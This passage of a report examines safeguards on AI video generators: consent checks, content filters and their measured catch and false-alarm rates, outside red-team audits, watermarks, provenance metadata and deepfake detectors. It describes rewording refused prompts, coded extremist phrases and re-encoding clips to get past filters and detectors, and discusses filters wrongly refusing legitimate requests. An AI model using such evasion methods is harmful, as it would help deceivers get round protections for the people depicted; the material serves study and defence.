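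The committee has nevertheless drafted a rule, 901(c), to keep in reserve. A party that calls an item an AI fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial. A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers openly AI-made evidence, such as a program's comparison of two artworks, and wouldn't help with deepfakes. The committee put that on hold too, and planned to consult technical experts on both proposals in the autumn. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

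### The burden on honest parties

The first step of the draft rule would protect people with real footage, because a lawyer couldn't make an opponent prove a video genuine just by calling it a deepfake. Judges can already stop lawyers from telling juries, without evidence, that nothing on video can be trusted. The committee cites *Lee v. City of Troy*, in which a defence lawyer claimed without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The plaintiff lost before the court reversed the judgment in 2021.

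The second step could be hard on an honest party. The committee's explanatory note says that testimony from a witness with knowledge would ordinarily no longer be enough, since the witness may sincerely believe in a fake. The party might need the original file, the phone that recorded it or a forensic expert. Brinsa argues that a recording's credibility will depend increasingly on its history. Much like the liar's dividend in politics, this would put some honest people at a disadvantage, since it favours police forces and companies that log their footage over a bystander who has only a forwarded copy.

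The number of honest people who would have to prove their videos authentic depends on what evidence of fakery courts require first. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 videos offered in court are fakes, and that opponents run every video through a detection tool that flags 80% of fakes and 5% of genuine videos. The tool would flag 8 fakes and about 50 genuine videos. If a flag alone were enough to trigger the inquiry, about six in seven of the parties who had to prove authenticity would be honest. Courts could avoid most of these needless inquiries by requiring more than a detector's score, but some good fakes would then get through.

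### Which harms depend on better generators

Live-call fraud depends least on general video generators. The leading generators produce finished clips, but a caller who takes questions needs video that responds immediately, which requires live face-swapping and voice cloning. When the Arup fraud took place in January 2024, public generators made short clips, mostly without speech, so they probably played little part in it. The Italian frauds worked without any video. A better generator could still produce a recorded message to play during a call.

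Recorded advertisements depend somewhat more on general video generators. Older tools can already make a celebrity appear to say new words, but they need suitable footage. A generator that takes a photograph and a script can place the same celebrity in any setting and language, which makes it cheaper to produce many versions and replace those that platforms remove. Consent checks on uploaded photographs would target this use directly. They would also make it harder to show a private person in an invented scene, although a blackmailer can often use a still image instead.

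False evidence is probably the misuse that better generators help most. A general video generator can invent a collision, an injury or an assault, which a face swap cannot. The clip might not need to show a recognisable face, so a filter for real people's likenesses could miss it. Courts are also used to short, silent security footage from a fixed camera, so a fake does not need long takes or natural speech.

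## Filtering requests and checking consent on a hosted service

The developer of a hosted video generator can filter requests and finished videos, clean the training data, restrict what each account may do, and have staff review suspicious cases. Each safeguard misses things that another can catch, so developers use several together.

The most detailed public account of such a system covers OpenAI's Sora, which shut down in April 2026. Google and ByteDance use similar safeguards but publish much less about how well they work, so most of the available figures are for Sora.

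### What each safeguard can catch

Developers start by removing unwanted material from the training data. OpenAI filtered out the most explicit and violent content and some hate symbols, according to its *Sora System Card* (2024). Google removed unsafe captions and personal information from the data for Veo 3, according to its technical report *Veo*, and dropped near-duplicates to make the model less likely to reproduce particular clips. A model trained on very little explicit footage will be bad at generating it, whatever the prompt. But a model trained only on ordinary footage can still make many harmful videos, since a fake missile strike requires only streets, smoke and sky, and a fake endorsement only a person talking to a camera. Cleaning the data also doesn't protect a particular person if users can upload a photograph of them.

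Screening requests saves computing power, because the service can refuse before it generates anything, and the user's words often reveal what they intend. For the first Sora, OpenAI combined lists of blocked words, a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) that examined text and pictures together, and a language model customised to look for specific problems such as deceptive content. It also compared uploads with known child sexual abuse material using a tool from the child protection organisation Thorn, rejected confirmed matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US. This comparison can only find known material, so OpenAI also ran a Thorn classifier to look for new abuse material.

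An innocent request can lead to a harmful video, as in Google's example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore. Harmless words and pictures can also be harmful together, as when a caption about a pig accompanies footage of someone from a marginalised group. Google therefore measured violations during Veo's development with a classifier that examined the caption and the video together.

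Screening the finished video catches content that the model added to the user's request. Sora 2's filters scanned frames, written descriptions of the scenes and a transcript of the speech, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). One filter was a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained on its content policies. Sound needs its own check because the model may add speech that the user didn't request. When testers from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) requested a cartoon child in a shirt praising "764", the name of a network that exploits children, Sora 2 added a line in which the child called 764 the best number ever.

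A transcript records the words spoken but not whose voice speaks them. If an executive's cloned voice asked a colleague to call a new number, the transcript would look harmless. OpenAI acknowledges in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that perfect protections for audio are difficult.

Scanning video takes computing time, so developers check only a sample of frames. The first Sora's filters checked two frames per second for child safety and one per second for election deception. In video that runs at 24 frames a second, that is one frame in 12 and one in 24. Users expect to wait for video, so a service can run slower, more careful checks on it than on text.

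Account limits matter because users can try again. If a filter misses 5% of prohibited requests and each attempt is independent, a user with unlimited attempts has a better than even chance of success within 14. If the service suspends the account at the third refusal, the chance falls to about 14%. Real users probably succeed more often, since they learn from each refusal and can open new accounts.

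An account's history can also reveal a pattern that no single request shows. OpenAI's red-teamers took clips that the first Sora had allowed and edited them in several steps until they had prohibited content that one request couldn't have produced. Limits by age and by feature reduce the number of people who can try this. OpenAI opened the first Sora only to adults and let only some of them upload pictures of people. Sora 2 was open to users 13 and older, with stricter filters for those under 18, and at launch it didn't accept uploads of any video or of photorealistic images of people.

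Human reviewers can consider context, which software handles worst. OpenAI points out that a protest scene may be legitimate fiction but is disinformation when presented as a current event. Its reviewers focused on possible child abuse material and other severe harms, and penalized users could respond. Reviewers are slow and expensive, so a service can send them only a small share of its videos.

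### Likeness consent

Content filters detect nudity, gore or hate, but a video with none of these can still wrong the person in it. To enforce likeness consent, a service has to confirm that the person whose face or voice appears has agreed to its use.

Sora 2 checked consent through enrolment. Users recorded themselves from several angles and spoke on camera (WYSU, 2025), then chose who else could make videos with the resulting "cameo". OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters". Owners could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete any video that used their character, including other people's unpublished drafts. They could also switch on stricter settings that prevented embarrassing scenes or major changes to their appearance.

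Enrolment is a strong check because the person who gives permission has to be in front of the camera, so a man who has only photographs of his former partner can't enrol her. Google's avatars work the same way, and users must also read numbers aloud, which presumably prevents someone from passing the check with an old recording. As live face-swapping improves, developers will need to red-team the enrolment step too.

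In March 2026, OpenAI added a much weaker consent check, which let users upload photographs of family and friends after stating that those people had agreed. A boy making a sexual deepfake of a classmate would lie, so OpenAI applied stricter content limits to these videos than to those made with enrolled characters, and stricter limits still if the person looked young. The filters therefore provided nearly all the protection for the person in the photograph. The statement mainly gave OpenAI grounds to punish a user who had lied.

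ByteDance restricted the use of real faces in its video generator, Seedance 2.0. In February 2026 it suspended a feature that could generate a version of someone's voice from a photograph of their face, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Its Chinese app Jimeng stopped accepting reference photos and videos that looked like real people, and users had to record their own image and voice as a live check. Sixth Tone reported that the system blocked uploads of celebrities' faces and verified the identity of users who wanted to appear in their own videos. When ByteDance released the model outside China in its video editor CapCut, it blocked generation from any image or video with a real face, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0*.

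A general block on faces protects private people better than a list of blocked celebrities does, because the software only has to detect a face, not identify it. But it also prevents more legitimate uses. Jimeng's rule covered anything "real-human-like", so it would exclude a filmmaker's invented character if the picture looked like a photograph.

The face block may not apply on every service that offers Seedance 2.0. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists it as a CapCut feature, but several other services, including Higgsfield, also sell access to the model. A developer that wants the same limit for every customer has to enforce it on the servers that run the model or require it in contracts with resellers.

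Public figures are easier to protect because a service can recognise their names and faces. Sora 2 refused text requests for living public figures unless they had enrolled. Google's filters for business customers reject photorealistic depictions of prominent people unless Google has approved the customer's project, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*. Google's Omni model doesn't accept uploaded images of "certain recognizable people", according to *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, which doesn't specify who they are. According to the same page, Google's filters differ by region, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK can't upload images of minors for editing or edit any uploaded videos. A model's documented safeguards may therefore not be the ones that apply in a given country.

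Dead people can't enrol to give consent, and OpenAI at first let users depict them freely. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. After complaints about videos of Martin Luther King Jr., the company let the representatives of dead public figures ask it to block such videos, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI therefore required living people's consent in advance but left the families of the dead to opt out.

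OpenAI limited the right to the "recently deceased" without defining the term, as International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* noted. It is unclear whether the term covers King, who died in 1968. A fixed period would be clearer. California law, for example, gives heirs control over the use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. But a period that long would let families control depictions of many twentieth-century figures, which would be a loss for teachers and documentary makers. OpenAI acknowledged a strong free speech interest in depicting historical figures but decided that families should have the final word.

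### What the developers measured

To test Sora 2, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts that red-teamers had written to produce prohibited videos. It ran them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, graded the videos, and measured how many of the unsafe ones its filters blocked and how many of the harmless ones they let through. The table converts the second figure to a false-alarm rate.

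| Type of content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The filters missed 1.6% of the sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and about 4% of those that didn't. Missing fewer of the first kind is the right priority, because a sexual deepfake harms the person it depicts. The self-harm filter blocked nearly everything it should have, but it also had the highest false-alarm rate. The hate filter raised fewer false alarms but missed more, and OpenAI could probably have caught more hateful videos by accepting more false alarms.

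OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each row, so it is hard to judge how precise the figures are. If the 95.1% for violence is based on 500 unsafe videos, the margin of error is about two points either way. If it is based on 50, the margin is about six. The card also omits any results for child abuse material, fraud or impersonation, although OpenAI had filters aimed at all of them. The legal limits on testing may explain the omission of child abuse material, but not the other two.

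A third gap is that OpenAI may have tested the filters on prompts it had already used to adjust them. It adjusted the filters based on what its red-teamers found, and it also built the test from red-teamers' prompts. If some prompts served both purposes, the rates overstate how well the filters handle new prompts. The card doesn't mention a separate set of prompts kept for the final test.

The card for the first Sora is older but gives more detail about sample sizes. In a test on nudity and suggestive content, with about 200 prohibited requests per category, checks on the request stopped 97.25%, and adding checks on the finished video raised this to 97.59%. The output checks therefore stopped about an eighth of the requests that had passed the first checks. Requests that get past one filter tend to get past the next, so two safeguards together stop far fewer than they would if they failed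 independently. Some of the remaining requests may also have produced harmless videos, which the output checks were right to pass.

The same card reports a test of a classifier that estimates whether a picture shows someone under 18, using 4,974 images. The classifier missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children (2.1%) and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults (2.6%). It also flagged 323 of 1,050 pictures of fictional children, such as cartoons, which OpenAI meant to allow. The card gives the accuracy on realistic adults as 99.28%, but 1,334 correct out of 1,370 is 97.4%, so the figures for realistic and fictional adults seem to be swapped.

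In testing, about 81% of the images that the classifier flagged showed realistic children, but nearly a third of all the test images did. If children appeared in only 2% of uploads and the rest showed real adults, about 43% of the flags would be correct. Mistakes may be more common for some racial groups, since OpenAI cites research suggesting that such models underestimate their ages.

A developer could truthfully advertise different success rates for the same safeguards, depending on the denominator. *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, one of OpenAI's newer documents on still images, reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts to the better of its two new models ended with the user seeing an unsafe image, so about 99% did not. But 77% of the prompts produced a safe image without a filter blocking anything, and the filters blocked another 21.9%. The filters therefore stopped about 95% of the unsafe images,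 which is close to Sora 2's rates.

Google's report on Veo 3 explains that, before the release decision, a separate team evaluated the model for child abuse, harassment, deepfakes and other harms, using test data that the model's developers never see. This is a better design than testing on the prompts that shaped the filters. However, Google gives no rates and states only that the safeguards "effectively reduced content safety violations". It did disclose that Veo 3 could turn a photograph into quite good deepfakes, though it judged them worse than those from specialist tools and harder to control, especially in speech.

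Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card for Omni Flash lists automated and human evaluations, red-teaming by specialists outside the development team, automated red-teaming and an ethics review. It doesn't state how many requests each involved, how many prohibited requests the filters caught, or how many harmless ones they refused. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for the newer Omni 1.2 Flash, dated 5 November 2026, which is a better starting point for assessing the current model.

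ByteDance reports that its global safety and intellectual property teams tested Seedance 2.0 with an outside red-teaming partner, but it does not seem to have published catch rates. The only numerical evidence on its filter comes from RA-Bench, where the filter blocked a sixth of requests. Many people would want a service to refuse some of those requests for fake crisis footage, but a documentary maker might send very similar ones.

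### What outside audits found

The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, sent the same 50 prompts to four video generators between August and October 2025. The prompts covered Holocaust denial, antisemitic conspiracy theories, extremist symbols and references to mass shooters. According to ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, Sora 2 refused 60% of the prompts, Google's Veo 3 refused 20%, Hedra's Character-3 refused 4% and the first Sora refused none.

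Sora 2's 60% is far below the 96.8% that OpenAI reported for extremism and hate, but both figures can be right. The ADL counted every video as a failure, even a tame one, and noted that the videos varied in how closely they followed the prompts. OpenAI's image figures show that a hostile prompt often produces a safe picture. The ADL also chose some prompts for their obscurity, including coded phrases that extremists use to get past moderators. Such prompts may be new to a filter, and some of the resulting videos look innocent to anyone who doesn't know the code. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, a 2026 study of 307 antisemitic AI posts, found the same weakness in moderation after posting. The posts that social media platforms left online mostly relied on coded language, humour or stereotypes.

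Three of the four generators, all except Sora 2, produced a video that mostly matched a request for a Jewish man with fangs drinking blood. This is harder to excuse because the libel is very old and well known, and recognising it takes no specialist knowledge. Hedra responded that it bans people who try to get around its safeguards and uses outside moderation companies, according to JNS's *Despite safeguards, AI video tools produce Jew-hatred, violent content, ADL says*.

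NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether Sora 2 would make videos of false news stories (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora*). The testers used the 20 false claims that had spread most recently, leaving out six about named public officials because OpenAI already blocked those. Sora 2 made videos for 11 claims at the first attempt and for 5 more after the testers reworded the refused requests up to twice. These 16 claims included all five that had started with Russian influence operations. If the six excluded claims had been tested and Sora 2 had refused them all, it would have made videos for 62% of the claims rather than 80%.

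The five successes after rewording show that a refusal rate for single requests overstates protection against a determined user. Most of the videos took the form of a news broadcast, and a filter can't refuse a fake news report unless it can tell that the claim is false. The claims spread between 24 September and 10 October, days before the test, so many were probably newer than anything in the filter's training data. Consent rules didn't stop Sora 2 from generating an invented Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company was dropping its Super Bowl sponsorship, because the video didn't use a real person's likeness.

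Sora 2 mostly enforced its rule on public figures. It blocked requests that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and indirect descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. An indirect description of Zelensky got through on 10 October, but the same request failed on 15 and 16 October from several accounts. Either OpenAI had fixed the gap or the outcome varied by chance, and one attempt per prompt isn't enough to tell which.

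A small set of hand-written prompts can prove that a failure exists and reveal large differences between products. The gap between 30 and 10 refusals on identical prompts is too big to be luck. But such a set can't show how often a service fails in ordinary use, since nobody knows how many real users send anything like those 50 prompts. Even if the prompts were a random sample of hateful requests, 30 refusals out of 50 would be consistent with any true rate from about 46% to 72%, and 16 videos out of 20 with any rate from 58% to 92%.

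Neither audit included harmless requests, so a generator that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Google notes in the Veo report that refusing every request would break none of its policies but would be useless. An auditor could catch excessive refusals by pairing each hateful prompt with a similar harmless one, such as a request for a history lesson about the same libel.

Several prompts that the first Sora had accepted no longer worked on Sora 2, but the ADL had shared them with OpenAI earlier in 2025. The improvement may be general, or it may partly reflect OpenAI's knowledge of those prompts. A fair retest needs new prompts of the same difficulty alongside the old ones.

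Nobody appears to have repeated either audit on the leading video generators of late 2026, and the best performer, Sora, has closed, so it cannot be retested in its original form. The nearest evidence concerns still images. In October, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, reran election disinformation tests from the spring on six image generators and found real improvement at only one company (Ahmed and Doyle 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*). Video generators may differ, but this is a reason not to assume that their refusal rates have risen since 2025.

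### What the error rates mean at scale

A filter that catches 95% of prohibited requests can still let through many prohibited videos. Suppose users send 17 million requests a day, roughly the worldwide rate implied by the lower estimate of annual volume. If 0.1% of those requests are prohibited, 850 of the 17,000 prohibited requests would get through each day. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, it would block about 170,000 of them each day.

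The filter would block about 186,000 requests a day, and only about 9% of them would be prohibited. A service that punished users automatically after one block would therefore mostly punish innocent people. Having people check every block wouldn't be practical for most companies, because at one minute each, the checks would take 3,100 hours a day, or about 390 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

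The developer can move the threshold, but each step gets more expensive. The rates below are invented for illustration, with the same traffic throughout.

| Setting | Prohibited requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Prohibited videos made per day | Harmless requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.3% | 1,700 | 51,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 850 | 170,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 170 | 849,000 |

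Moving from the lenient to the middle threshold causes about 140 extra refusals for each additional prohibited video that the filter stops, and moving from middle to strict causes about 1,000. Frustrating a thousand users is justified if it prevents one sexual deepfake of a child, but hard to justify if it prevents one slightly too bloody battle scene. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of content, and the differences between the rows of Sora 2's results suggest that OpenAI did.

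The assumed 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Sora 2's rates ran from 0.9% to 5.4%, but OpenAI may have measured them on harmless videos that resembled prohibited ones, which are harder to judge than ordinary requests. If so, false alarms would be rarer in everyday use. The share of prohibited requests is a guess, and the number of harmful videos rises in proportion to it. If 1% of requests were prohibited, the service would make 8,500 harmful videos a day at the middle setting.

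False alarms are unlikely to fall on users at random. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that text models refused 14% of requests for politically critical material about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A video filter with the same bias could have a low average false-alarm rate and still refuse the activists who most need to criticise their governments. A developer would find this bias only by measuring false alarms separately by country, language and subject.

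## Marking generated video and detecting it once it spreads

When a harmful clip gets past a service's filters, someone usually downloads it and posts it on a social network, where other people copy it. Developers therefore mark the videos their generators make so that platforms and viewers can recognise them later. When a clip has no mark, people have to rely on software that looks for traces of generation in the picture.

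### How each mark works

A visible watermark is a logo or caption that software draws over the frames, as OpenAI did with Sora's videos. Viewers can read it without any tool. It is weak proof that a video was generated, though, because anyone can draw the same logo on real footage, and a person caught on camera would have a good reason to make the footage look fake.

A hidden watermark is a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see. Google uses one called SynthID, and had put it on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how it works. Google trains two neural networks together. The encoder, f, takes a finished image x and returns a nearly identical copy, f(x), that contains the mark. The decoder, g, takes any image and scores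 how likely it is to contain the mark. During training, software alters each image at random before the decoder sees it, for example by cropping or compressing it. Calling that alteration τ, training looks for the pair of networks that makes this error as small as possible on average:

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark, and the second for finding one in an unmarked image. The condition limits the visible difference, d, between the original and the marked copy to a small amount, ε. A larger ε would make the mark tougher but easier to see.

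After training, Google runs unmarked images through the decoder and sets a threshold so that only a tiny share of them, such as one in a thousand, score above it. It can also let the decoder abstain when a score is unclear. The mark can also carry a message to distinguish between the companies or models that use the system. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits.

Reading the message in a mark is harder than detecting the mark. After ordinary alterations, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly, but if the errors were independent, it would get all 136 right only about 57% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because errors tend to be concentrated in the most heavily altered images. Even so, a developer that wants to trace a clip to one customer needs extra bits to correct errors.

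For video, Google checks the picture and the sound separately and tells the user which segments contain the mark. A positive result shows that a Google tool made or edited at least part of the file, but the event may still be real if someone used the tool to change one detail of genuine footage.

Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies. The records are known publicly as Content Credentials. According to C2PA's guide to the standard, the generator first writes a record of statements about the video, including one that AI created it. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the video changes, and adds it to the record. Finally, it signs the record with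 a private key and embeds the signed record in the file. An app that checks the video recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, uses the matching public key to verify the signature, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

Valid credentials prove that the named signer issued the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but the signer may have signed a false statement. Credentials carry far more detail than a watermark, and cameras can also use them to sign recordings, which helps show that footage is real.

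However, credentials are fragile. A platform that compresses an upload produces a new file, which no longer matches the old hash. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can break or remove credentials. C2PA's remedy is a hidden watermark in the video that leads to a stored copy of the credentials. This helps only if the checking tool looks for that copy, and Google's Gemini app doesn't support credentials stored away from the file.

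People who want to hide where a video came from can remove any of these marks.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A clip may have no mark because a camera recorded it, because its maker used a generator that adds none (or an open-weight model with the marking switched off), or because the mark was lost on the way. How much a missing mark should reassure a viewer depends on how many generated clips keep theirs. If a share b of all clips is generated, and a share m of the generated ones still has a readable mark, then the chance that an unmarked clip is generated is

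b(1 − m) / (1 − bm)

If one clip in ten is generated and a third of the generated clips keep their marks, a clip without a mark still has a 6.9% chance of being generated, compared with 10% before the check. If nine in ten keep their marks, the chance falls to 1.1%. But these are averages over all generated video, most of which isn't made to deceive. A fraudster can choose a generator that adds no mark, so almost none of the clips that matter most will carry one, and checking for a mark barely changes the viewer's estimate.

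Companies give users different advice about what a missing mark means. OpenAI's public checking tool, which handles images and audio, draws no firm conclusion when it finds no mark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells users that a missing SynthID mark means Google's AI didn't make or edit the file. The same page says the mark may be undetectable after many alterations, so the first statement is too strong. Asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe", and it doesn't want unsigned media to become second-class. That may be hard to avoid, because as more people sign their recordings, liars can more easily dismiss genuine unsigned ones as fake.

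A viewer also has to know which tool to use. Gemini recognises only Google's SynthID marks, and it accepts clips shorter than 90 seconds, with a limit of about five minutes of video a day. A separate service, described on Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, is open to everyone and also recognises SynthID marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Neither can detect other kinds of watermark.

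### Whether marks survive copying

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs, altering each in 30 common ways, such as cropping, rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks. It found 99.72% at the harshest settings and 98.06% when the researchers combined several harsh alterations. The best of the other methods found 90.62% at ordinary settings and 83.37% at harsh ones. Google tested its own system, but the gap is large and the paper covers more alterations than earlier work.

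If those rates held for video and one clip in ten were marked, about 99% of the clips the decoder flagged would carry the mark. By comparison, people who called a clip generated would be right about 23% of the time on the earlier figures.

The rates may not hold for video, because the tests used still images of 512 by 512 pixels. Video compression discards more detail than photo compression does, partly by reusing pieces of neighbouring frames, and a clip may be compressed again at every upload. *COVER* (2026), a paper on video watermarks, identifies vulnerability to compression as the main weakness of existing methods, whose designers treat compression as one distortion among many. Its own method stores the mark in the compressed representation that a video encoder produces, where it should be less exposed than in fine pixel detail. Researchers proposing a new method have a reason to stress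 the faults of old ones, but developers should still test their watermarks on videos that have been through real platforms.

A small test suggests that hidden marks can outlast visible ones. NewsGuard removed the visible watermarks from five images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro and asked Gemini about them. Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. Five images are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Gemini may have judged some of them by their appearance rather than by a hidden mark.

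Credentials did much worse in a test by The Washington Post. Its reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that the file's credentials identified it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight social platforms using default settings. No platform kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was generated. One video can't show how often each platform fails, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight failed to keep the credentials.

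### How often platforms show a label

Even if a mark survives, viewers benefit only if the platform reads it and tells them. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

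Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second test, from March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

Much of the failure comes from companies writing and reading different kinds of metadata. According to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, OpenAI and Google record that a file is AI-made in C2PA metadata, while Meta uses an older type of photo metadata. Instagram seems to read only the older type, and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pictures made with Meta's tool would get no label on LinkedIn, and pictures made with OpenAI's would get none on Instagram. If Indicator took similar numbers of items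 from each company, this alone would explain why LinkedIn labelled about two-thirds. OpenAI and Google also use different versions of the C2PA standard, which some platforms handle inconsistently.

These audits show nearly the best case for labeling, because Indicator used generators from large companies that have promised to mark their output, and it wasn't trying to hide anything. A deceiver's clips would be labeled less often. Because the audits mixed images and videos, the rates for video alone could be higher or lower.

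Platforms' written policies are patchy too. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 popular social platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds had explicit rules on AI-made content, mostly about disclosing it or applying existing rules to it. The rest relied on general moderation policies.

### How detectors perform on current video

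A detector is software that predicts from the footage itself whether a clip is generated, so it needs no cooperation from the generator's developer. Liang and colleagues tested three types of detector on RA-Bench, their collection of matched real and generated crisis clips.

The first type is seven traditional detectors, networks trained to separate real from generated pictures or videos. The researchers scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random generated clip as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. On public test collections the seven had scored between 67.6% and 98.6%, averaging 84.2%. On RA-Bench their average fell to between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar footage rather than better fakes, because the public tests used different videos.

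At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real clips, the detectors caught on average 6.7% of the clips from open-weight generators and 4.4% of those from commercial ones. Random flagging at the same rate would catch 5%. A good public score didn't guarantee a good result on RA-Bench, where the detector that ranked second of six on the public test came last.

General-purpose AI models did a little better. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 63.4% in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of fakes it caught and the share of real clips it recognised, so guessing would score 50%. Its score ranged from 74.5% for clips from LTX to 54.3% for clips from Seedance 2.0, which had also fooled people most often.

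The researchers also tested Skyra and BusterX++, two systems made by training general models further on generated video. On the 633 fakes that had fooled all five human reviewers, Skyra's two versions reached a balanced accuracy of 72.0% and 74.5%, but both fell to 53.7% when the researchers replaced the timestamps in its instructions with frame numbers. Skyra had apparently relied on timing information that happened to differ between the real and generated clips, which wouldn't help it with a clip from the internet. BusterX++ labeled nearly every clip real and caught between 4.1% and 9.1% of the fakes.

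Fakes that start from a real picture are harder for these specialised systems to detect, as they are for people. The researchers used Wan 2.2 to make the same 1,830 scenes in three ways. Across five set-ups of Skyra and BusterX++, the systems caught 70.5% of the clips made from text alone, 42.7% of those that began with a real frame, and 28.3% of those with a real frame at each end. Since deceivers will usually start from a photograph, the figure for text alone overstates how well the systems would detect deceptive videos.

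Detection fell most when the researchers imitated what happens to a clip as people share it. They re-encoded 150 real clips and their generated counterparts, which cut the share of fakes that the specialised systems caught from 46.0% to 29.9%. After the researchers also halved the resolution, lowered the frame rate and added a news-style badge, the systems caught 1.4%. Their balanced accuracy was then 47.1%, which means that they labelled about 7% of the real clips as generated, a larger share than for the fakes.

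Adding only the badge to the re-encoded clips cut the share of fakes caught from 29.9% to 14.0%, even though the badge changes nothing in the scene. The systems seem to have treated the look of a news broadcast as evidence that the footage was real, a mistake people make too.

RA-Bench didn't test commercial detection services, which may do better, or clips with sound, which might contain other traces a detector could find. But its results are a good reason not to let a detector alone decide whether to remove a video or accuse someone of faking it. Even an accurate detector would give only a probability, whereas a valid signature identifies the company that issued it.

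The developer of a hosted generator can also recognise its own videos by storing a fingerprint, a short numerical summary, of each one and comparing suspicious clips with these records. Gowal and colleagues explored this for Google and found that its weaknesses complement those of a watermark. A watermark is more likely to miss a generated image, while a fingerprint search is more likely to match an image the generator didn't make, and these false matches increase as the database grows. A developer may therefore have to delete old fingerprints, and then it can no longer recognise the clips they came from. Requiring both a watermark and a matching fingerprint would also make it much harder to frame the developer by forging a watermark.

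### Whether warnings work on viewers

A fake video may still influence viewers after a platform finds and labels it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people.

The first two experiments used a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. The researchers had swapped another actor's face onto the official. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which background noise covered the confession. Everyone then judged whether the official was guilty and explained why. The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat.

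| Share who thought the person guilty because of the video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fake | — | — | 53.3% |
| Experiment 2, fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Experiment 2, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Experiment 3, fake | 87.5% | — | 56.0% |
| Experiment 3, real | 83.3% | — | 78.9% |

In the control groups, which couldn't hear the confession, the figures were 12.0% in the first experiment and 10.4% in the second. Against that baseline, the specific warning in the second experiment removed about half of the fake's effect, though this estimate is rough because only 34 people saw the fake with that warning. Disbelief in the warning may explain part of the result, but not all of it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still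 relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

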